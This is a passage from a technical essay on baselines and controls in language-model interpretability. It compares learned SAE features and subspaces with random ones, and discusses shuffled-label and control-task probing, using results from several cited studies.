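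Its largest gap comes from matching mathematical statements in the proof language Lean 4 to their counterparts in another, HOL Light. These are the mean reciprocal ranks:

| Dictionary | All latents weighted equally | Rare latents weighted more |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.484 | 0.349 |
| SAE | 0.493 | 0.898 |

With equal weights, the two dictionaries score almost the same, both slightly below the 0.539 that the full activations reach. The similarity between two items then depends on the overall geometry, which a random projection roughly preserves. Weighting by rarity treats each latent as a separate piece of evidence. If two statements share a rare SAE latent, they probably share a specific idea. Sharing a rare random latent is much weaker evidence, and giving it extra weight made matching worse.

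### What probing accuracy can rank

Probing accuracy can distinguish a trained SAE from a random one, at least on SAEBench. It also correlates with quality to some extent among trained SAEs. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on synthetic activations and measured how closely their decoder vectors matched the known features. On tasks involving features that the SAEs had the capacity to learn, the rank correlation between probing accuracy and this measure was 0.48 to 0.87. Probing doesn't use the decoder, so the correlation presumably arises because encoders and decoders improve together in training.

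Accuracy tracks dictionary quality less closely near the top of the scale. Readouts with 16 latents identified single features with over 99% accuracy for almost every trained SAE, while the average cosine between decoder vectors and true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A readout with 16 latents can compensate for a mediocre dictionary, so tests with one or a few latents are often more informative.

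Probing also doesn't reliably distinguish similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants that differed in one setting, each from three random starts. On one-latent sparse probing, a different variant scored best for each random start. Only sae-probes, with one or five latents, detected a small consistent difference. Much SAE research compares similar variants in this way, and a researcher who trains each variant once could easily pick a winner by chance.

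The clinical results show that two dictionaries can predict an outcome about equally well even when one has far more features that match human concepts. Better statistics wouldn't remove this limit, so researchers who want features they can describe need to test the descriptions directly, against a random dictionary of the same size and with the same screening.

If prediction is the only goal, the relevant baseline is an ordinary probe on the full activations. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes sometimes beat ordinary methods on individual datasets, but they could not design a combination of the two that consistently beat a combination of ordinary methods alone.

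## Learned subspaces compared with random subspaces of the same size

Sparse probing looks for a concept in a few separate latents. Other studies look for it in a subspace and say that it "lives in" *k* dimensions of the activations. The evidence is usually that the subspace contains much of a vector related to the concept, or that removing the subspace changes the network's behavior. Both results depend on *k*, because almost every subspace contains part of any given vector, and a large subspace usually contains much of it.

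### How much a random subspace captures

A random *k*-dimensional subspace of a *d*-dimensional space contains on average *k*/*d* of the squared length of a fixed vector $x$, as in the proof of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma. The squared cosines between $x$ and any *d* perpendicular directions add up to 1. If the directions are random, each squared cosine averages 1/*d*, so those for the *k* directions that span the subspace add up to *k*/*d* on average. This is the null value, the share to expect if the subspace is chosen independently of $x$.

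The argument makes no assumption about $x$. It applies to a probe's weights, to the difference between two activations, and to the average over any collection of vectors, however uneven their distribution.

The share follows a beta distribution with parameters $k/2$ and $(d-k)/2$ (Bell, 2026, *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*). When $k$ is much smaller than $d$, its standard deviation is about $\sqrt{2/k}$ times its mean. For 16 dimensions out of 4,096, the mean is 0.39% and the standard deviation is 0.14 percentage points. Fewer than one random subspace in a thousand would capture at least 1%.

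A share of a vector's length is easy to confuse with a share of its squared length. A subspace that captures 0.39% of the squared length captures about 6% of the length, because length shrinks by $\sqrt{k/d}$, as the distance between class means did earlier. A reported share of 6% is therefore about 16 times the null value if it refers to squared length, but about equal to the null value if it refers to length.

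Researchers often compare a small learned subspace with its complement, the space of all directions perpendicular to it. The complement has an advantage because it has many more dimensions. If the $k$-dimensional subspace were chosen at random from a $d$-dimensional space, its complement would still contain $1-k/d$ of a vector's squared length on average, so this is the null value for the complement.

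### A split that mostly reflects size

Bell asked how much of a user's prompt someone could recover from a stored activation. One measurement was the margin, the distance from an activation to the nearest activation for another possible next token. Bell divided the activation space into a behaviour subspace, which contains the *k* directions in which small changes affect the model's loss most, and an identity subspace, which is its complement.

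In GPT-2 Small, whose activations have 768 dimensions, the median margin was 47.4. With *k* = 128, it was 18.7 within the behaviour subspace and 43.6 within the identity subspace. One might conclude that the model uses some directions to make predictions and others to tell prompts apart. But the identity subspace has 640 dimensions, and the margins are close to what random subspaces of each size would keep:

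| *k* | Margin kept by behaviour subspace | Random, *k* dimensions | Margin kept by identity subspace | Random, 768 − *k* dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 64 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 128 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 256 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

(The random values are $\sqrt{k/d}$ and $\sqrt{1-k/d}$, since the margin is a length.)

In TinyLlama, the behaviour subspace and a random one both kept 0.2377 of the margin. Across ten models, the fraction kept at *k* = 128 closely followed $\sqrt{k/d}$. Bell notes that earlier work took this pattern as evidence for a low-dimensional behaviour channel, although random subspaces produce it too. The clearest exception was Phi-2, where the behaviour subspace kept 0.257 of the margin and a random one 0.214.

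The same subspace looks far from random when judged by its effect on predictions. Bell replaced a middle-layer activation in GPT-2 Small with its projection, ran the remaining layers, and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved. Keeping only the 128 behaviour dimensions moved them by 2.97 nats, compared with 6.34 for 128 random dimensions. Keeping only the other 640 dimensions, the identity dimensions, moved them by 5.85 nats, so size can't explain why the behaviour dimensions preserved predictions better.

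The result was reversed in Mistral-7B. The identity subspace alone almost preserved the predictions (0.065 nats), while the behaviour subspace alone changed them greatly (5.29 nats). Bell infers that the information Mistral uses to make its prediction lies in the identity subspace. This comparison is less informative than the one in GPT-2 Small because the identity subspace has 3,968 dimensions and the behaviour subspace has 128, so size alone would favour the identity subspace.

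Another problem with the Mistral result is that Bell estimated the behaviour subspace from only 200 examples. The subspace contained 99.3% of the gradient energy (the total squared length of the loss gradients) in one such sample. But 200 gradients span at most 200 dimensions, so the best 128 must contain at least 64% of the energy for any model. On 200 new examples, the same subspace contained 6.7%, about twice the 3.1% (128/4,096) expected of a random subspace of the same size. The estimated subspace may therefore be close to an arbitrary choice of 128 dimensions, which would help explain why removing it did so little.

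### A small share well above the null

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to detect malicious prompts, using 18 datasets. The AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation but fell to 0.912 when Fomin tested each dataset with a probe trained without it. One possible reason is that the probes had partly learned to recognise datasets.

To look for this, Fomin merged two similar datasets and trained a second classifier to predict which of the remaining 17 datasets a prompt came from. The 16 main directions of that classifier's weights form a dataset-identity subspace, which contained 9.2% of the safety probe's weight vector, compared with 0.4% for random subspaces of the same size. Fomin describes these as shares of the "norm", but they must be shares of the squared length, because the null value $k/d$ is 16/4,096, or 0.39%.

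The overlap is thus about 24 times the null value, yet 91% of the safety direction's squared length lies outside the subspace. The angle between the direction and the subspace is about 72 degrees, compared with 86 for a typical random subspace. A reader might dismiss the overlap after seeing only the 9.2%, or think the two signals were nearly the same after seeing only the factor of 24.

Fomin also removed the subspace and measured performance on left-out datasets again. Performance fell by an average of 1.75 percentage points, while removing each of ten random subspaces of the same rank changed it by an average of only 0.02 points (standard deviation 0.13). The effects on some individual datasets were much larger, with accuracy rising by 21.4 points on one and falling by 34.4 on another. If the subspace had held only misleading information about datasets, removing it should have helped overall.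 Fomin concludes that the dataset and safety directions partly overlap, but doesn't claim to have shown that they are causally entangled.

A random subspace is probably too easy a comparison. Both classifiers learned from the same activations, whose variance is uneven, so their weights could overlap by more than 0.39% even if their labels were unrelated. Some overlap is also built into the benchmark, because 11 of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, and for those the dataset determines the safety label. A stricter control would train a probe for an unrelated property of the same prompts and measure its overlap with the dataset-identity subspace.

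### Large effects with little specificity

In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) tested subspaces by removing them. They used five categories of request that models often refuse, including copyright violations and sexual content. For each request, they recorded activations under an instruction to comply and under an instruction to follow safety policies strictly. The two main directions of the differences between these activations formed a rank-2 subspace for each category.

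They then removed a subspace from the activations and measured the change in the log-odds of the answer "REFUSE" over "COMPLY". These are the average sizes of the change over the last 12 layers:

| Model | Prompts from the same category | Prompts from other categories | Random rank-2 subspace | Ratio of same category to random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4.06 | 3.71 | 0.013 | 319 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.03 | 4.73 | 0.025 | 198 |
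| Mistral-7B | 3.11 | 2.99 | 0.021 | 147 |

A change of 4.06 multiplies or divides the odds by 58, whereas a change of 0.013 alters them by about 1%. (An appendix gives the range of ratios as 24 to 319, but the averages in its own tables start at 147. Ratios for individual layers of Mistral run from 11 to 366.)

The learned subspaces clearly matter for refusal, but much of the ratio's size comes from the weak control. Two random dimensions out of 4,096 contain on average 0.05% of an activation's squared length, so removing them barely changes the activation, and dividing by an effect near zero gives a huge number. The control also doesn't match the learned subspaces in variance. Removing two other high-variance directions might also have a large effect, even if they had nothing to do with refusal.

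The other categories provide a better test of specificity. Removing a category's subspace changed answers in that category by only 4% to 9% more than in the others. Each subspace therefore has a large effect on refusal in general but is only slightly specific to its own category, as Sharma and colleagues emphasise. They also found that the subspaces overlap. Even after they removed the directions most closely related to the decision to refuse, the average squared cosine between two categories' subspaces was between 0.27 and 0.67, compared with about 0.0005 (again *k*/*d*) for random rank-2 subspaces.

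Random interventions can have large effects. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) describes edits to Qwen2.5-3B that should make it answer with the value from an alternative setting, such as the colour that something has in a painting. Replacing the activation's component along one learned direction succeeded 88.3% of the time, but using one random direction succeeded 58.3% of the time, because the edit leaked the colour through any direction. The learned direction therefore closed 72% of the gap between the random baseline and perfect success. The formula *k*/*d* gives the random baseline for a share of squared length, but researchers have to measure the baseline for a change in behaviour.

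### Increasing the number of dimensions

Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured how the share captured by a language subspace grows with its rank. They gave models the same mathematics problems in 11 languages. For each problem, they subtracted the average activation over all its translations, and then took the main directions of what was left. They tested how much of the difference between two translations of a new problem lay in these directions. At layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B, which has 3,584 dimensions, the average shares of squared length were:

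| Rank | Learned subspace | Random subspace | *k*/*d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47.9% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| 20 | 56.5% | 0.56% | 0.56% |
| 100 | 74.0% | 2.76% | 2.79% |

As the rank rises from 10 to 100, the learned subspace captures a larger share of the differences between translations, but its advantage over a random subspace falls from a factor of 171 to 27. Comparing ranks by share can therefore give the opposite order from comparing them by ratio. It is more useful to measure what the added dimensions contribute. The last 80 add 17.5 percentage points, or 0.22 each, about eight times what a random dimension would add. The differences between translations are therefore concentrated in a few dimensions, but many others each contribute a little, and no rank in the table marks the end of the language subspace.

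Punglia and colleagues also used a harder control, the ten main directions of the activations, found without any language labels. They compared it with two rank-10 language subspaces on a second set of problems. At the middle layers where language subspaces captured least, the results for two of their four models were:

| Rank-10 subspace | R1-Distill-7B | GLM-Z1-9B |
|---|---|---|
| From differences between translations | 29.6% | 39.5% |
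| From the average activation of each language | 24.0% | 32.8% |
| From activations without language labels | 26.5% | 34.6% |

The label-free directions captured more than the subspace built from language averages and came within five points of the one built from translations. All three look very successful compared with the random subspace, which captured less than 0.3%. That comparison shows that translation differences are not spread evenly over all dimensions, but the differences could still follow the directions in which all activations vary most. Most of the 29.6% and 39.5% is therefore weak evidence that the learned directions are specific to language.

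### Looking outside the subspace

A subspace can do well on all these measures even if the concept is also present outside it. To check for this, one can remove the subspace and train a new probe on what remains.

Punglia and colleagues made this comparison using probes that identified the language of a problem. On unedited activations, the probes were always right. Removing the ten dimensions built from language averages lowered the existing probes' accuracy to between 24% and 36% in three of the four models, where chance is about 9%. In the fourth, R1-Distill-7B, accuracy was still 95%. Removing ten random dimensions left accuracy at 100%. These results alone do not establish that three of the models keep language in those ten dimensions.

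But when Punglia and colleagues trained new probes on the remaining activations, accuracy was at least 99.7% in every test, even with 100 dimensions removed. The old probes had failed because their weights relied on the removed directions, although other directions still carried the information. Removing the label-free directions had a similar effect on the old probes, reducing their accuracy to between 19% and 36% in the same three models.

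Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) report a more extreme case in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*. They split activations into two parts, the principal components that account for 98% of the variance and the remainder. At many layers of the larger BLOOM models, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, two components were enough to reach 98%. At those layers, a probe restricted to the main components did no better than chance at identifying which of ten languages a text was in, while a probe on the remainder was right 96% to 99% of the time.

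A direction's share of the variance is therefore a poor guide to how much information it carries about a concept. For this reason, an existing measure of how far models share representations across languages gave misleading results. The measure keeps only the main components and counts how often tokens from one language look more typical of another. Those components lacked language information, so the measure indicated a high degree of sharing, even though almost any linear probe on the full activations could have distinguished the languages.

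Subspace size also matters in the complement test. Removing two of a model's 4,096 dimensions leaves 4,094, so it is unsurprising that a probe can still identify the language. The two removed components held nearly all the variance but, surprisingly, carried no usable information about the language.

If a probe scores highly on the complement of a subspace, the concept is not confined to that subspace, but it may still be concentrated there. Suppose two Gaussian classes are 20 standard deviations apart, with equal noise in every direction, and a subspace contains 90% of the squared distance between their means. The classes are still 6.3 standard deviations apart in the complement, where a probe can be 99.9% accurate. Accuracy near 100% both before and after removal is therefore a poor measure of how much of the separation the subspace held.

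### The same mistake with angles

High-dimensional geometry can also make ordinary angles look meaningful. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, studied the unembedding matrix of Gemma-2B, which contains one vector for each token the model can output. They whitened the space, rescaling it so that these vectors vary equally in every direction, and then estimated a vector for each of 957 concepts from that concept's tokens.

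They reported that the step from a broad concept to a narrower one, such as from "animal" to "mammal", is perpendicular to the vector for the broad concept. They also found that the members of a category form a simplex, which generalises the triangle and tetrahedron to more dimensions, and that more complex concepts form polytopes built from simplices.

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* repeats the analysis with nonsense categories that should not have this structure, such as one containing "toaster", "penguin", "jelly" and "cactus". These produced the same right angles and simplices as the animals, and so did an untrained unembedding matrix with random entries. Words for joy were nearly perpendicular to the direction for sadness, although one would expect them to point the opposite way. The abstract calls the original results "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces".

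Part of the explanation is that unrelated vectors in high dimensions are usually close to perpendicular. In Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions their typical cosine is about 0.02, so finding a right angle is not evidence of structure. The simplices are even less surprising, because a few points in thousands of dimensions form a simplex unless one of them lies in the flat space spanned by the others, which almost never happens with random vectors.

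In reply, Park agreed that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines and added several in a new version. One replaced each concept's parent with a random one, and the cosines were no longer near zero. Park took this as evidence that high dimension alone does not explain the right angles.

That much is correct. Let $p$ be the parent's vector and $c$ the child's. If the two are unrelated, they are roughly perpendicular to each other, so

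$$(c-p)\cdot p \approx -\|p\|^2.$$

For vectors of equal length, the cosine between $c-p$ and $p$ is then about −0.71, far from a right angle.

Yet the nonsense categories did produce right angles, and the likely reason is nesting. As a reader of the critique pointed out, the tokens for "mammal" are also among the tokens used to compute the vector for "animal". Suppose a parent concept has *n* tokens, whitening has made their vectors perpendicular with length 1, and a concept's vector is the average of its tokens' vectors. The parent's squared length is then 1/*n*. The child's average also has a dot product of 1/*n* with the parent, whichever of the parent's tokens it includes. Hence

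$$(c-p)\cdot p = \frac1n - \frac1n = 0.$$

Any subset of any set of tokens passes this test. With real vocabularies, whitening makes the vectors only approximately perpendicular, so the result is also approximate.

A random parent doesn't contain the child's tokens, so that baseline removes the nesting and can't be used to answer the objection. Park's other new baseline shuffles the unembedding vectors among the tokens. It is the fairer control because it keeps the nesting but destroys the meaning of each category. The evidence for a geometry specific to real concepts therefore depends on how much real concepts differ from shuffled ones.

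## Shuffled labels and control tasks

The shuffled-label control tests whether a probe with this many features and examples could have fitted meaningless labels, whereas random directions and random subspaces test the choice of features.

### How many labellings a hyperplane can fit

In 1965, Thomas Cover counted the labellings of a set of points that a linear classifier can fit without error. Suppose each point has *k* features and the points are in general position, meaning that no hyperplane contains more than *k* of them (in a plane, no three lie on a line). The classifier, with *k* weights and an offset, can then fit every labelling of up to *k* + 1 points, and exactly half of all labellings of 2(*k* + 1) points.

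Cover's argument, which *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) outlines, adds the points one at a time. Treat the offset as one more weight, so that there are $n = k+1$ weights, and let $C(p,n)$ be the number of labellings of *p* points that the readout can fit. Now add a point. If a hyperplane that fits the old labelling can pass exactly through the new point, tilting it slightly puts that point on either side, so the old labelling extends in two ways. Otherwise it extends in only one. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so $C(p,n-1)$ of the old labellings extend in two ways. Therefore

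$$C(p+1,n) = C(p,n) + C(p,n-1),$$

and the solution is

$$C(p,n) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\binom{p-1}{i}.$$

The fraction of the $2^p$ labellings that a linear classifier can produce equals the chance that *p* − 1 fair coin tosses give at most *k* heads. For four points in a plane, this is the chance of at most two heads in three tosses, or 7/8. If the points are the corners of a square, a straight line can produce 14 of the 16 labellings. The other two give opposite corners the same label and adjacent corners different labels.

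The share of labellings that a readout can fit falls fairly sharply as the number of points grows. A readout on 50 features can fit every labelling of 51 points and half the labellings of 102 points, but only about 5% of the labellings of 120 points.

Real activations may not be in general position. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) notes that if they lie in a smaller subspace, the theorem still applies with the dimension of that subspace. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) proves that the formula is an upper bound for any set of points.

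### Perfect on training examples, useless on new ones

An ordinary probe on Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 weights and an offset, so it can fit any labelling of 2,305 activations in general position. If it is trained on 800 film reviews with shuffled labels, it can reach 100% training accuracy. On 200 held-out reviews, also with shuffled labels, it will score about 50%, give or take 3.5 points.

With fewer features, the probe can't fit everything, but it still does better than chance on the examples it was trained on. Suppose we fit the readout by least squares, and let $\gamma$ be the number of weights, including the offset, divided by the number of training examples. The prediction for each training example is a weighted sum of all the training labels. Its own label has an average weight of $\gamma$, and the other labels add noise with a variance of about $\gamma(1-\gamma)$. The training accuracy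 on shuffled labels is therefore about

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}}\right).$$

For a readout on 50 features, this gives:

| Training examples | Labellings that a readout can fit perfectly | Training accuracy, shuffled labels | Held-out accuracy, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 102 | 50% | 84% | 50% |
| 200 | Almost none | 72% | 50% |
| 800 | Almost none | 60% | 50% |

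A training accuracy of 72% on 200 examples is therefore not evidence that the features encode the labels. Held-out accuracy stays at 50% for probes of any size, provided that the test labels were not used to build them.

### When test labels leak into the analysis

Suppose there are 1,000 examples with shuffled labels, 800 for training and 200 for testing, and a dictionary of 16,384 features unrelated to the labels. The correlation between any one feature and the labels is zero on average, with a standard deviation of 0.032. A researcher picks the 50 features with the strongest correlations over all 1,000 examples. Their correlations average about 0.10 in absolute value, and they are as strong on the test examples as on the training examples because the search used both.

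A classifier that adds up those 50 features, after flipping the sign of any with a negative correlation, gets about 77% of the test examples right if the features are independent, even though the labels are meaningless. If the researcher picks the features using only the 800 training examples, the accuracy falls back to 50%.

Choosing a layer has a smaller effect. On 200 test examples, the best of 40 useless probes would score about 58% if their errors were independent, and less in practice because neighbouring layers have similar activations.

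A shuffled-label control catches both mistakes, but only if the shuffle comes before every step that uses labels. If the researcher picks features with the real labels and then shuffles the labels only for the readout, the control will score 50%, which wrongly suggests that the real result isn't inflated.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, took precautions against such leaks. They used cross-validation within the training data to choose how strongly to penalise large weights, so the test data did not influence the choice. They also kept all the activations from each question on the same side of the train-test split. Otherwise, a probe can score well on test examples that are nearly copies of training examples, since activations from neighbouring tokens are very similar.

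### Random labels that a probe can learn

A sound procedure always scores about 50% on held-out shuffled labels, so this score doesn't show how much a probe memorises. This matters when the same inputs recur, as words do. A probe for grammar might learn only that "the" is an article and "dog" is a noun, and do well on new sentences because they contain the same words.

To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) created random but consistent labels in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adjective. For the control task, they drew one random tag for each word in the vocabulary, with the same frequencies as the real tags. If they drew "adjective" for "dog", then every "dog" in the training and test sentences was labelled an adjective. The tags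 have no linguistic pattern, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and remembering its tag.

Even a probe that memorised the label of every training word would not score 100%, because some test words never appear in training. But a fairly small number of common words make up much of any text, so a probe can score well without memorising the whole vocabulary.

Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it for ELMo, an older language model, using a linear probe and a multilayer perceptron (a small neural network, here with one hidden layer). They also limited each probe to an internal bottleneck of 10 numbers:

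| Probe | Real tags | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, bottleneck of 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Multilayer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Multilayer, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes score almost the same on the real tags. On the control task, the large multilayer probe scores more than 20 points higher than either linear probe, so its extra 0.1 points on the real task could easily come from memorising words. The linear probe's 71.2% is also high for meaningless tags. Dropout, the most common way of regularising probes at the time, did not reliably reduce memorisation.

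Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. In part-of-speech tagging, the linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer and that probes there rely on it more, so the higher accuracy may not mean that the first layer represents parts of speech better.

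High selectivity doesn't show that training put the information in the probed layer. A linear probe still had a selectivity of 20.6 on a version of ELMo with untrained upper layers and trained word vectors.

### Is memorising wrong?

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues reject the idea behind control tasks. They object that the made-up labels don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, depending on the sentence, but a control task gives it only one tag. The best solution to such a task is a lookup table that gives each known word its training tag and each unknown word the most common tag. The researchers also ask why memorising should count against a probe, since people learn much of language by memorising words.

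Their deeper objection is that extracting information and learning the task are the same thing. They define the aim of probing as estimating the mutual information between the activation *R* and the label *T*,

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R),$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label and $H(T\mid R)$ is what remains after one sees the activation. Any probe gives a lower bound on this quantity, and a more accurate probe generally gives a tighter one. On this view, one should always use the best probe available and ignore selectivity.

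As a baseline, they compared activations from multilingual BERT with fastText vectors, which are the same for a word in every context. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. BERT reduced it to 0.23 bits and fastText to 0.39, so context removed only another 0.16 bits. In six of the eleven languages tested, BERT had no measurable advantage or did slightly worse. In theory BERT can't do worse, because its activation determines the word. It did worse in the estimates because the probes had limited data and did not extract all the information in the activations.

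The objection about ambiguity is sound, and it limits what can be concluded from selectivity. A control task measures how well a probe can memorise words, which is only one way to score well without detecting grammar. The argument from mutual information is less useful for judging a small set of features. With enough random features, a readout can recover the activation exactly, so by this measure they are as good as any learned ones. Mutual information doesn't measure whether a concept can be read more simply from one set than from another. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge this gap and recommend that future work define "ease of extraction" more rigorously.

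### Counting the bits

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes such a measure. In its setup, a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The description length is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels. If the activations make the labels easy to predict, few bits are enough.

In one version, the sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without any compression. Both sides then train the same probe on those labels, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the receiver has all the labels. With *K* possible labels and blocks that end at examples $t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_S$, the total is

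$$L = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_i(\text{labels in block } i+1),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability assigned by the probe trained on the first *i* blocks. A probe that needs many examples before it predicts well wastes bits on the early blocks. The measure therefore reflects how quickly the probe learns as well as how accurate it ends up.

Voita and Titov repeated the experiment on ELMo with a multilayer probe that had two hidden layers. Layer 0 holds the word vectors, before the network has processed any context:

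| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control task | Bits, real tags (thousands) | Bits, control task (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

Selectivity is negative at layer 0 because a vector that is the same for every "love" can determine the word's control tag but not whether it is a noun or a verb. Description length still ranks the tasks as expected, with the control labels taking 75% more bits to encode than the real tags. A second way of computing it gave 163 thousand bits for the real tags and 267 thousand for the control labels. Of ten probes that varied in size and type, eight were more accurate on the control task at layer 0, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

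Description length is a better measure of how easily a probe can learn the labels, but a short code for 50 learned features would show that they are special only if 50 random features needed a longer one.

### A control score also depends on the network

Control tasks were meant to measure the probe. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found that the result depends on the network too. Instead of training a classifier on activations, they trained a prefix, a string of 200 artificial tokens placed before the text, to make GPT-2 output the right tag. They compared this with ordinary probes on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights:

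| Method | Real tags, trained | Control task, trained | Real tags, random weights | Control task, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| Multilayer probe | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |

The prefix has the lowest selectivity of the three, at 19.8 points against 40.8 for the linear probe. But on the random network it does little better than always guessing the most common tag, which suggests that it learns hardly anything by itself. Li and colleagues conclude that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as on the probe. A trained network makes it easier to tell words apart, which helps with any labelling based on words.

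That doesn't remove all doubt about the prefix method. A prefix works through the network's own layers, so it may memorise well in a trained network and fail in a random one only because random layers are hard to steer. The 74.5% still means that the method can get high scores for meaningless labels on a trained network. Selectivity is therefore best for comparing probes on the same activations, and comparisons between networks are much harder to interpret.

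### Shuffling within groups

A more flexible control shuffles labels only among examples that share some suspicious property. The property still predicts the labels exactly as well as before, but the labels are otherwise random.

Mehrafarin and Konstas used this design to study chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. They copied the activation at each token of the reasoning into a second run, where the model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. For 25 tasks and two models, they trained probes to predict this outcome from the activation alone.

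Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe might only detect position. To check, Mehrafarin and Konstas trained one set of control probes on random labels that were the same for every activation at a given position. For a second set, they shuffled the real labels among the activations at each position. These are the average AUROCs:

| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
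|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The second control gives mean selectivities of 0.284 and 0.263. These are differences in AUROC, so they can't be compared with Hewitt and Liang's 26 points of accuracy. With the control at 0.552, even a perfect probe would have a selectivity of 0.448. All 50 probes scored above this control, but the probe for questions about causes on Qwen did so by only 0.042, with an AUROC of 0.524.

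Position therefore explains very little of the probes' success. The control does not rule out other simple explanations, because shuffling within a position also mixes easy questions with hard ones and numbers with ordinary words. A probe that detected easy questions would also have high selectivity. Shuffling the labels within each question would test for that.

### A random-label test that can't fail

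In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes for four concepts (ambition, investigation, democracy and envy) on seven language models. As a check, they randomised either the training labels or the words given to the model, then tested the probes on the original test set. Accuracy fell to about 50% in both cases, and they took this as evidence that the probes do not learn the concepts on their own.

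The random-label result would have been about 50% for any probe, however much it had memorised, because random training labels contain no information about the real test labels. The control is still useful for catching errors in the code or data split, but it doesn't measure the probe's capacity.

Cover's formula gives the fraction of possible labellings that a linear probe can fit. For Llama-3-8B, the probes had 4,096 weights and were trained on 70% of each dataset. If the activations are in general position, a probe of that size can fit practically any labelling of the roughly 5,800 training examples for the concept "investigation" or the 7,200 for "democracy". It can fit about one in eight labellings of the 8,300 examples for "ambition", and almost no labellings of the 10,700 for "envy". So for at least two of the concepts, a probe could memorise all the random training labels and still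 score 50% on the test.

Abdelwahab and colleagues also reduced the activations to fewer dimensions, keeping those with the most variance. This is a better check on capacity because a probe with 80 dimensions has little room to memorise 8,300 labels. At that size, the ambition probe for Llama-3-8B still scored between 80% and 88% at the three layers they list.

### What a shuffled-label test lets through

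In the opening hypothetical, the 50 chosen features (90%) and the 50 random directions (88%) would both score about 50% with shuffled labels. They would beat their controls by about 40 and 38 points, so a random projection passes the test by nearly the same margin. The test shows that the features are related to the labels, but not that they do better than random directions.

A probe also passes the shuffled-label test if it detects something that is merely correlated with the labels. For example, in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B 250 questions from each of three datasets, meant to test deduction, induction and abduction (finding the best explanation) respectively. A linear probe on layer 32 predicted the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy, far better than in any of 5,000 random shuffles of the labels. They chose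 the layer using the same accuracy they reported, but picking the best of 41 layers could raise a useless probe's accuracy by only a few percentage points.

Every deduction question came from one dataset, every induction question from another and every abduction question from a third. The reasoning label therefore also identifies the source, and the probe might be detecting subject matter, vocabulary or layout. Shuffling the labels breaks their link to reasoning type and to all of these features at once, so it can't show which one the probe detects.

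Sahoo and colleagues go further and conclude that the separation is "entirely" due to format. Their main evidence is that accuracy fell to 33.5%, about chance, after they removed everything a linear model could predict from the source, the number of answer options and response length. But removing what the source predicts also removes what the type of reasoning predicts, since the two labels are the same. Accuracy would have collapsed even if the probe had detected real differences in reasoning, much as it did when Roger removed the direction between two class means. They acknowledge in their limitations that the method may remove genuine signal.

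The rest of the evidence is mixed. The probe remained nearly perfect when restricted to the two datasets with four answer options, so it didn't need the number of options to tell them apart. The model's written reasoning matched the intended type only 42.5% of the time, against 33.3% by chance, which suggests that it reasons in much the same way on all three datasets. The study establishes that 100% accuracy in this design is no evidence for distinct types of reasoning, but it doesn't establish that such differences are absent.

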